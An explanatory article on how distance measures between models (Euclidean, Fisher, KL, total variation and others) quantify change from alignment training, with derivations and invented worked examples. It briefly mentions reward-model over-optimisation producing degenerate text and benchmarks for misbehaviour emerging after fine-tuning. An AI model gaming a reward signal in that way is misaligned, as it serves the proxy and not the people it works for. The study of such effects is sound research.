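# How the choice of distance metric affects measurements of change in alignment training

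## What does it mean to say that training moved a model?

Alignment training is training that developers give a language model to make it more helpful, honest or safe. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Researchers who study alignment training often report how far it moved the model from its starting point as a single number, with a larger number meaning a bigger change. They also report what the model lost in the process, usually as a drop in its scores on tests of general ability.

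Researchers can measure how far training moved a model by comparing, before and after training, its weights, the probabilities it produces for given prompts, or its results on particular tests. Each comparison allows several definitions of distance, and the distances need not agree. A claim that some method "barely changes the model" therefore means little until the reader knows which distance the researchers used.

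### From weights to responses

A language model is a neural network, a fixed sequence of calculations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI used for its early alignment work, came in a version with 175 billion of them. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the model looks up a vector of numbers for each token (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). A series of layers then transforms these vectors, producing intermediate results called activations. Finally, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

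That yields probabilities for a single next token. To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Small changes in token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If training lowers the probability of every token in a 100-token response by 5 percent of its value, the probability of the whole response falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent of what it was. Each response is also sampled from a very large number of possible responses, so the same weights can produce two different answers to the same prompt, and a difference between answers doesn't prove that the model changed.

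### The main kinds of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of alignment training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, token by token. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) points out that plain SFT has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Developers can add one.

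Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the method its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

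The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. If training pushes too hard for high scores, the language model can end up producing repeated text, strange characters or sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and train the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before the training step under study. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a smaller β lets the model move further to increase reward.

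Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Its data are pairs of responses to one prompt, a chosen one y_c and a rejected one y_r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains counted from the reference model. Only the gap matters. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. So a DPO run can do exactly what its loss asks and still move the model in a direction nobody chose.

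Unlearning aims to remove something the model has learned, such as instructions for making a pathogen or the text of a copyrighted book. A common method trains the model to do worse on a "forget" set of texts while keeping its performance steady on a "retain" set. Some methods scramble the activations on the forget set instead of targeting the output probabilities. Staying close to the reference model is half of the goal, because everything except the target should stay the same.

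Developers combine these methods, sometimes over many rounds, so it can be unclear which model counts as the one "before" training. In RLHF, the reference model is most often the one that came out of SFT. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead define the adverse effect of a whole series of safety stages relative to the model that entered the first stage. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) draws a related distinction between drift from a fixed reference model and drift from the model as it was slightly earlier in training. Over a thousand steps, a model can move very little at each step and still finish far from where it began. Reports of distance therefore need to name the reference model.

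### Four places to measure the change

The most literal way to compare two models is by the Euclidean distance between their weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Computing it requires two models of the same architecture, but no test prompts or judgement about what counts as good behaviour. The distance doesn't account for what the weights do, so a change of a given size can fall on weights that hardly affect any answer or on weights that affect nearly all of them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight changes from fine-tuning as "not generally interpretable". The paper introduces an add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, and demonstrates it on hidden behaviours and newly taught knowledge.

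One can also run the same text through both models and compare activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference on the first few tokens of random text often indicates what the fine-tuning was for, and that adding an amplified version of this difference to the model's activations produces text resembling the fine-tuning data. But the researcher has to pick a layer and a set of texts, and decide which differences count. If training rotates all the activation vectors in one layer and the next layer rotates them back, the activations change a great deal without changing the model's answers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists six families of transformations that a measure may or may not ignore. Which ones it should ignore depends on the context.

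Output comparisons use the probabilities, or the logits behind them, that the two models assign to next tokens in the same text. KL divergence is one such measure. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits across many contexts and ranks the tokens that best characterise the fine-tuned model, as a clue to what training taught it. Output distances come much closer to what a user would notice, but they cover only the text that the researcher fed in. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may give similar outputs on one set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy, and differ on unfamiliar ones. Output distances also don't account for meaning. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "big" to "large" adds as much to the distance as moving ten points from "Sorry" to "Sure" at the start of a reply to a dangerous request, provided the starting probabilities match.

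Researchers can measure change in meaningful terms by scoring behaviour. Both models answer a chosen set of prompts, a person or a program grades the answers, and the researcher compares the rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, reports each change as a share of the largest possible increase in misbehaviour. If the original model misbehaves on 20 percent of prompts and the fine-tuned one on 60 percent, the shift is 40 points out of a possible 80, or 0.5. A negative value means that fine-tuning improved the model. The benchmark's error bars come from resampling the test items 300 times, but each fine-tuning set-up ran with only one random seed, so they leave out variation between training runs. The bigger limitation is that scores cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Grades are also coarse. If the probability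 of a refusal drops from 99 percent to 60 percent, most sampled answers will still be refusals.

These four comparisons are connected because, with the prompt fixed, weights determine activations, activations determine output probabilities, and the probabilities determine how often each graded behaviour occurs. Two models with the same architecture and identical weights will therefore match at every later stage, so a real difference in behaviour implies some difference in the weights. But different weights can produce the same outputs, and a large change at one stage does not necessarily mean a large change at the next.

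### Why researchers want the number

Developers use distance to limit how far training moves a model, as in the KL penalty above. Lambert describes much of RLHF research as studying how best to use a "KL budget". He adds that engineers watch the KL distance during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

Measuring distance also makes comparisons between methods fairer, because one method can seem to learn more only because it was allowed to change the model more. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* therefore compares fine-tuning updates at the same drift from the same reference model. It averages the divergence over the reference model's outputs, on the grounds that the main worry in fine-tuning is the loss of old abilities, and that such losses should show up in text the reference model is likely to produce.

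Another possible use of a distance is to predict damage that nobody has tested for. A modern model has far more abilities than any set of benchmarks covers, so a single, easily computed number that predicted such damage would be very useful. Whether any distance can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between forgetting, loss of safety and the return of unlearned knowledge.

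Finally, researchers cite a small distance as evidence that an intervention was minimal. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that teaches models to say "I don't know". On the paper's question-answer pairs, the average KL divergence from the original model was lower after this method than after ordinary SFT. The paper infers that the method preserves the original model's probabilities more faithfully, and that this helps to maintain its underlying knowledge. The first inference nearly restates the measurement, provided it is limited to those question-answer pairs, but a KL value alone cannot establish the second.

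### The alignment tax and the Pareto frontier

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses in training that makes it safer. Some papers call it the safety tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, stated the worry early: aligned models might turn out weaker than raw ones. Ouyang and colleagues found a tax in InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the training greatly reduced the losses but did not remove them entirely. Sun and colleagues write the definition as a subtraction:

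alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after

A model whose general score drops from 70 to 66 has an alignment tax of 4 points, and one that rises from 70 to 71 has a tax of −1. The result depends on which tests make up the general score, and averaging them can hide a large loss in one ability behind small gains in others. Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, avoids this in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by defining the tax separately for each capability. Leike also proposes measuring the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs in use to get back to the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing power, so the tax is 100 percent.

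The term has wider uses. Leike also counts the cost of developing the alignment method and the delay before release as taxes, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the complexity of putting a method into practice. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more troublesome definition, which assumes a loss from the start: the safety tax is the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that the studies usually cited for the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems better, since experiments should show whether the loss is inevitable.

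Researchers can compare models on safety and capability together using the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other tested model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose model A scores 90 on safety and 60 on capability, model B scores 80 and 70, and model C scores 78 and 65. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B beats it on both measures. The choice between A and B depends on how much someone values safety relative to capability. The frontier includes only tested models, and a new method may beat all of them, so the frontier's downward slope doesn't prove that improving safety must reduce capability. Researchers also draw frontiers with distance on one axis, such as reward gained against KL divergence from the reference model. The choice of distance metric then helps determine which methods are on the frontier.

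### Two interventions, one reference model

Here is an invented case. A laboratory has a model that gives harmful answers to 20 percent of the prompts in a safety test. Two teams each start from that model and train it with a different method. Both bring the rate down to 5 percent. The laboratory then measures how far each result lies from the reference model:

| Invented figures | Intervention A | Intervention B |
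|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training | 5% | 5% |
| Euclidean weight distance | 10 | 2 |
| Average KL divergence per token on ordinary prompts | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Intervention A moved the weights five times as far as intervention B did, but B moved the output probabilities five times as far as A, measured by KL divergence. The team behind each intervention reports that its own method was gentler, and each has a correct measurement to support the claim. Which intervention changed the model more?

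## How do Euclidean, Fisher and KL distances work, and how are they related?

Intervention A changed the weights more than intervention B did, but changed the output probabilities less. The Fisher information matrix relates these two measurements by describing how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the output probabilities. For a small enough step, it can be used to approximate the KL divergence from the change in weights.

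### Distances between weights

Let θ be the list of all the reference model's weights, θ′ the same list for the trained model, and Δθ = θ′ − θ the step between them. The Euclidean distance is

‖Δθ‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)² )

This number tends to grow with the number of weights, so a distance of 10 may be large for a small model and trivial for a large one. Dividing by the size of the original weights helps. Most weights sit in matrices, and if training changes a matrix W into W′, the relative Frobenius distance is

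‖W′ − W‖_F / ‖W‖_F

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0.01 means that the change is one percent of the size of the original matrix.

The spectral-norm distance is the largest factor by which W′ − W can stretch any vector, so it limits how far the change can move that layer's output for an input of a given length. A change to a 100 × 100 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if it acts in a single direction, but 0.1 if it is spread evenly over all 100 directions.

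### Distances between outputs

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to output y, and t(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it. The usual distances are:

- Forward KL = Σ r(y) log[ r(y) / t(y) ]
- Reverse KL = Σ t(y) log[ t(y) / r(y) ]
- Total variation = ½ Σ |t(y) − r(y)|
- Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(r ‖ m) + ½ KL(t ‖ m), where m is the average of r and t
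- Chi-squared divergence = Σ (t(y) − r(y))² / r(y)

Each sum runs over all possible outputs, and researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, warn that some authors define total variation as twice the value above and that authors differ on the order of the arguments in chi-squared.

The L2 distance compares the two networks' output vectors, f_r(x) and f_t(x), as if they were points in space:

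L2 distance = √( average over inputs x of |f_t(x) − f_r(x)|² )

*Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) found that a few hundred inputs were generally enough to estimate distance in function space to within a few percent for small image classifiers.

A true metric is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Several of these "distances" don't meet all three conditions.

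| Distance | Symmetric? | Upper limit | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean weight distance | yes | none | yes |
| Relative Frobenius | no | none | no |
| Spectral norm (one matrix) | yes | none | yes |
| Forward KL, reverse KL | no | none | no |
| Total variation | yes | 1 | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | yes | ln 2, about 0.693 nats | no, but its square root is |
| Chi-squared | no | none | no |
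| L2 between output probabilities | yes | √2 | yes, on the chosen inputs |

KL violates the triangle inequality, which matters when alignment training has several stages. Suppose one stage raises the probability of some behaviour from 50 to 55 percent and the next raises it to 60. The reverse KL between the models before and after each stage is about 0.005 nats, but between the first and final models it is 0.020 nats, twice the sum of the two stages. So adding up the KL of successive stages can understate the KL between the first and final models.

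### The same ten points, twice

Suppose training raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 to 11 percent on one prompt, and from 50 to 60 percent on another. If each answer counts only as harmful or harmless, the reverse KL for the first prompt is

0.11 × ln(0.11 / 0.01) + 0.89 × ln(0.89 / 0.99) ≈ 0.264 − 0.095 = 0.169 nats

The other distances follow in the same way:

| Distance | 1% → 11% | 50% → 60% |
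|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L2 between output probabilities | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Reverse KL | 0.169 | 0.020 |
| Forward KL | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Chi-squared | 1.010 | 0.040 |

In both cases, ten more users in every hundred get a harmful answer, and total variation reflects that. KL depends on ratios of probabilities, and harmful answers became eleven times as common on the first prompt but only 1.2 times as common on the second. Reverse KL is the average evidence per answer that an answer came from the trained model rather than the reference, and it is about eight times as large on the first prompt. Total variation is therefore the better guide to how many more users get harmful answers, while KL is more useful for detecting that a rare behaviour has become common.

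The direction of KL matters most for rare behaviour. If safety training takes the harmful rate back from 11 to 1 percent, the forward and reverse values swap, and reverse KL is 0.081 nats. If it takes the rate from 1 percent to exactly zero, reverse KL is only 0.010 nats, while forward KL is infinite because the trained model never gives an answer that the reference sometimes gives. The usual RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, so it is small when a model stops saying something it rarely said, and large when it starts saying something the reference almost never said.

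Total variation can also hide how unevenly a change is spread. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten outcomes with the uniform one. In one, a single outcome has probability 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each; in the other, five outcomes have 0.2 each. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693 nats. The choice of distance can also greatly change the upper limit on how long a random process takes to settle. Gibbs and Su cite a process with a size parameter n that settles in at most n log n steps by total variation, 2n log n by KL and n² log 2 by chi-squared. For n = 100, these limits are roughly 460, 920 and 6,900 steps.

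The choice among most of these divergences matters much less when each output's probability changes by only a small proportion. KL, total variation, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared all have the form Σ r(y) f( t(y) / r(y) ), each with a different function f. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, shows that when the ratio t(y)/r(y) is close to 1 for every output, any two divergences with a smooth f agree up to a constant factor. KL in either direction is then about half of chi-squared, and Jensen-Shannon about an eighth. The second column of the table fits this almost exactly, but in the first column half of chi-squared is 0.505, three times the actual reverse KL. Total variation doesn't follow this pattern even for small changes, because its f has a kink at 1. Halving a small change halves the total variation but divides the others by about four.

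### Pinsker's inequality: from KL to a limit on behaviour

A KL value in nats has no obvious meaning for a user. Pinsker's inequality translates it:

KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)², so total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. So if the KL is 0.02 nats, the probability of any behaviour on those prompts, tested or not, has changed by at most ten percentage points. The inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL, so the smaller of the two gives the tighter bound.

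Pinsker's limit is nearly exact for the rise from 50 to 60 percent but loose for the rise from 1 to 11 percent. In the second case, forward KL gives a limit of 20 points and reverse KL gives 29, while the actual change is 10. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a refined version that is much tighter for probabilities near zero. For example, if the harmful rate is 1 percent in the reference model and the reverse KL is 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the new rate to 3.2 percent. The refined version limits it to about 1.6 percent, and solving the two-outcome KL formula exactly gives about 1.5. The two-outcome formula is valid here because grouping responses into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL.

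For whole responses, the guarantee weakens quickly, because the KL of a response is the sum of the KL contributions of its tokens. Intervention A had an average KL of 0.01 nats per token. Over a 100-token response that makes 1 nat, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 71 percentage points. Intervention B's 0.05 makes 5 nats, and the limit comes out at 158 points, which is no limit at all. Sason compares Pinsker's inequality with another one, due to Bretagnolle and Huber:

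total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

When the KL is above about 1.594 nats, this bound is the tighter of the two, and it never exceeds 1. But for intervention B it still allows a change of 99.7 points. So a small per-token KL doesn't rule out a large change in what the model does over a whole response.

*Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) notes that a small total variation does not generally guarantee a small KL. If the trained model gives one answer in a thousand that the reference would never give, total variation can be as low as 0.001 while reverse KL is infinite. A limit on chi-squared is stricter than one on KL, because KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared).

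### Why KL is close to half the squared Fisher distance

How much KL does a given step in the weights produce? For one prompt, let g(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of output y. It is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast log r(y) rises as that weight rises. The Fisher matrix for the prompt is

F_x = Σ r(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

and F is the average of F_x over a chosen set of prompts. The Fisher distance is √(ΔθᵀFΔθ), which weights each direction by how much it matters for the outputs.

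To connect this with KL, start from forward KL, the average of log r(y) − log t(y) over outputs drawn from the reference model. For a small step, calculus gives

log t(y) ≈ log r(y) + g(y)ᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀH(y)Δθ

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. Putting this into the formula for KL cancels log r(y) and leaves two terms:

KL ≈ − Σ r(y) g(y)ᵀΔθ − ½ Δθᵀ[ Σ r(y) H(y) ]Δθ

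The term linear in Δθ is zero. The product r(y) g(y) is the gradient of the probability r(y), and since the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, their gradients add up to zero. This makes sense because KL is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unchanged model is at a minimum, where the slope is zero.

For the remaining term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives

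H(y) = ∇²r(y) / r(y) − g(y) g(y)ᵀ

where ∇²r(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of the probability. Averaging over outputs turns the first part into Σ ∇²r(y), which is zero because the probabilities still add up to one. The second part becomes −F_x. What remains, after averaging over prompts, is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

with an error that shrinks with the cube of the step. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that the other direction of KL has the same leading term, so KL is nearly symmetric for small steps. The 0.020 in both KL rows of the earlier table is an example.

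Now take a model with only two weights and

F = diag(100, 0.01)

meaning that 100 and 0.01 are on the diagonal of the matrix and the other entries are zero. The step (0.05, 0) has a Euclidean length of 0.05, and its KL is about ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.125 nats. The step (0, 1) is twenty times longer, but its KL is only about ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats, which is 25 times smaller. Interventions A and B could differ in just this way, with A moving mostly along directions that barely affect the outputs.

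Such lopsided matrices aren't unusual. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) studied the matrix that plays the role of F for the L2 distance. Its eigenvalues measure sensitivity along independent directions. In an image classifier, the largest 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70 percent of the total early in training.

### The prompts are part of the distance

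F is an average over prompts, so the Fisher distance of a step depends on which prompts are used. Suppose the second weight in the example has an entry in F of 0.01 on ordinary requests but 0.4 on dangerous ones. The step (0, 1) then has a KL of about 0.2 nats on dangerous requests, forty times the value on ordinary ones. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, the average KL over all prompts is only 0.007 nats, which doesn't show how large the change is on dangerous requests.

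Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, therefore define a separate Fisher matrix for each "skill", such as refusing harmful requests, and average it over that skill's own prompts. They assume that the original model already performs each skill exactly as its developers wanted. The loss of a skill then equals the forward KL on its prompts, and the formula above applies for small steps. They use this formula to predict when fine-tuning damages safety. The assumption is an idealisation, but the reason for using each skill's own prompts holds without it, because a Fisher matrix averaged over general web text won't necessarily reflect sensitivity on jailbreaks.

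### When the approximation fails

The formula is accurate only when a step changes the log-probabilities very little. Even a short step can be too large if it makes a rare output many times more likely. Suppose the model's only weight is p, the probability of a harmful answer. Then F = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent, the formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats, which matches the actual KL divergence in both directions to two decimal places. For a rise from 1 to 11 percent, it gives 0.505 nats, while the actual KL divergence is 0.169 from the new distribution to the old and 0.081 from the old to the new. This error matters in safety training, which often deals with rare outputs.

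The approximation can also be far too low. F measures sensitivity only at the starting point, and a direction that barely affects behavior there may affect it much more further out. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the log-odds of refusing are a × b. At a = b = 0, changing either weight alone does nothing, so F is zero and every step has a Fisher distance of zero. But the step (2, 2) raises the log-odds to 4 and the probability of refusal from 50 to 98 percent, with a forward KL of about 1.3 nats. A Fisher distance of zero between two models therefore doesn't prove that they behave alike.

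### What diagonal and empirical estimates leave out

F has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. If the step is already known, ΔθᵀFΔθ can be calculated from gradients alone, because it is the average of (g(y)ᵀΔθ)² over prompts and over outputs sampled from the reference model. Martens also describes efficient ways to multiply a vector by F without writing out the matrix. But a method that limits the step during training needs something it can store in advance, and many methods keep only the diagonal of F.

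A diagonal estimate leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, and every entry of F is 1. The step (0.1, −0.1) doesn't change the sum, so its KL is zero. The step (0.1, 0.1) has a KL of about 0.02 nats. The diagonal estimate is 0.01 nats for both steps.

The "empirical Fisher" is another common shortcut. It uses gradients for the correct answers in a dataset instead of gradients for outputs sampled from the model. Martens gives an example in which a model has one weight, θ, and predicts the value θ with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The dataset contains a single observation, 0. The true F is 1 for every θ, but the empirical Fisher is θ². At θ = 3, it is nine times the true value. At θ = 0, where the model fits the data perfectly, it is zero, so changing the weight appears to have no effect on the model's predictions.

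Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that this problem is general. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher isn't a sampling estimate of F. It approaches F only if the model can match the true distribution of the data and there is enough data, and it shrinks towards zero when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly. In one of their regression tests, the empirical Fisher produced updates in nearly the opposite direction to those from F. Sampling one output per prompt from the model itself takes the same amount of computation and gives an unbiased estimate of F, so the empirical Fisher is hard to justify.

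The empirical Fisher is still common. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) found that public code for a well-known method of reducing forgetting computes the Fisher in several different ways. The most widely used one was even cruder than the empirical Fisher. A paper that reports a "Fisher distance" should therefore state which matrix it used and whose outputs the matrix was computed from.

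### Changing the units of the weights

The scale on which a program stores a weight is arbitrary. An engineer could store a weight at a tenth of its value and multiply it by ten whenever the model runs. The model would give the same answers, but every Euclidean distance that involves this weight would change.

In the example with F = diag(100, 0.01), let u₁ = 10θ₁ and u₂ = θ₂/10 be the new units. The step (0.05, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), and the step (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.1). The step that was twenty times longer is now five times shorter. KL hasn't changed, because the outputs haven't. The Fisher distance hasn't changed either, since F changes along with the units. If θ = Ju, where J is the matrix that converts new units into old ones, then

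F_new = JᵀFJ and Δθ = JΔu, so ΔuᵀF_newΔu = ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here F_new is diag(1, 1), and the two steps have KL of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 and ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, as before. Euclidean and Fisher distance coincide in these units, but Euclidean distance treats all weights as equally important in whatever units the program uses. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes a similar point about some popular measures of how flat a network's loss is, which change with the parameterisation unless the matrix that defines distance changes too.

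The invariance has two limits. A diagonal Fisher estimate is unchanged by rescaling individual weights, but generally not by a change that mixes weights together. Even with the full matrix, the formula is exactly invariant only when the conversion is linear. For example, if we describe the harmful-answer model by its log-odds instead of its probability, the rise from 1 to 11 percent is a step of 2.50 from a point where F is 0.0099, and the formula gives 0.031 nats instead of 0.505. The actual reverse KL is 0.169 either way. For very small steps, the two results agree, so a large gap between them is a sign that the step is too big for the approximation.

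A measure can be invariant and still be inaccurate. Martens shows that the empirical Fisher transforms in the same way as the true Fisher, so it can be wrong by the same amount in every system of units.

### Distances built into training

Researchers built these distances into training methods long before they used them to describe alignment. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. In the 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari proposed measuring the step by KL instead, which for small steps leads to the natural gradient:

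Δθ = −η F⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. If F = diag(100, 0.01) and both weights have the same gradient, ordinary gradient descent moves them equally far. The natural gradient moves the insensitive weight 10,000 times as far as the sensitive one. A small KL budget thus permits enormous movement in the weights, provided the approximation holds.

Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning explicitly limit how far each update can move the model. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, seeks the most reward from each update while keeping the KL from the previous model below a set value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, has the same aim but is simpler. Springer and colleagues point out that such constraints were originally meant to keep training stable, and that people in alignment later came to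 see them as a way of keeping a model near a safe reference. Limiting each update does not ensure this, because small updates can add up, so RLHF also needs a KL penalty relative to the fixed reference model.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies the Fisher distance to forgetting. After a network has learned task A, it trains on task B with the loss

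loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

where θᵢ,A is weight i at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher entry on task A's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the formula derived above, the penalty is λ times an approximate KL on the old task, without the interactions between weights. It inherits the weaknesses of that approximation, including the uncertainty over how the code computes Fᵢ.

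Benjamin and colleagues penalised the change in a network's outputs directly. They kept 1,024 old examples in memory and added the L2 distance between the network's old and new outputs on them to the loss. On a sequence of eight digit-recognition tasks, this preserved performance on the first task better than elastic weight consolidation did, but not better than synaptic intelligence, a related method. The penalty needs no Fisher matrix and doesn't assume that the step is small, but it only constrains the network on inputs that resemble the stored ones. The KL penalty in RLHF similarly applies to the outputs themselves, and developers have to estimate it from samples because they can't sum over all possible responses.

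## Why can weights and activations change a lot while outputs barely change?

In directions where the Fisher matrix shows low sensitivity, a model's weights can move some distance with little effect on its outputs. Other changes, however large, have no effect because many sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

### Different weights, same function

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons:

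output = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x)

| | Weights (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, −1, 1, 2) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | (−1, 3, 2, 1) | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| First neuron rescaled | (30, −1, 0.1, 2) | 6 | 4 | 27.0 |
| One weight nudged | (3, −1, 1.5, 2) | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |

Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the two terms in the sum. Rescaling also leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten cancel out. The distance grows without limit as the factor increases. The nudge is by far the shortest step in the table, but it is the only one that changes an answer.

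A layer with n hidden neurons has n! orderings, or about 3.6 million for ten neurons, and each neuron can also have its own scale. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have more symmetries of this kind. Their attention layers collect information from earlier tokens through several parallel units called heads. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated the vectors that each head passes on and applied the matching rotation to the next matrix, which left the layer's output exactly the same. Shuffling the heads along with their weights also preserved the output.

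Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add another symmetry. To save memory, developers often freeze a weight matrix W and train only an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For any invertible matrix M of the right size,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of factors give the same change to the model. Reversing the sign of every entry in both factors, for example, changes nothing in the product, but it moves the factors by twice their own length. Anyone who compares two adapters by weight distance should therefore compare the products BA and not the factors.

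These symmetries determine how far apart two equivalent models can be, but not how far training moves a model along them. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, and nothing in it swaps one neuron for another. The gradient has no component along a direction in which the outputs stay constant, so gradient descent with very small steps doesn't move the weights in that direction. Adam, the usual optimiser, can do so because it scales each weight's step separately. Permutations are therefore mainly a problem when comparing models from separate training runs. Within one fine-tuning run, directions with small but non-zero effects on the outputs probably matter more.

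### How the two distances grow during training

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues compared weight distance with function-space distance during training. They trained a small image classifier three times on the same 5,000 pictures, starting from different random weights. The runs began far apart in weight space and moved further apart, yet each fitted its training data perfectly and classified about half of the test pictures correctly. The networks started at almost the same point in function space, measured by the L2 distance between their outputs, and followed nearly the same path early on. Their outputs diverged later in training, so the final networks computed different functions despite their similar accuracy.

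The ratio of output change to weight change also varied within a training run, so no fixed factor converts one distance into the other, even for a single network. A given change in the weights altered the outputs more early in training than later, and the ratio settled at about the time the test error stopped improving. When Benjamin and colleagues compared successive passes through the data, larger weight changes went with smaller output changes for most of training.

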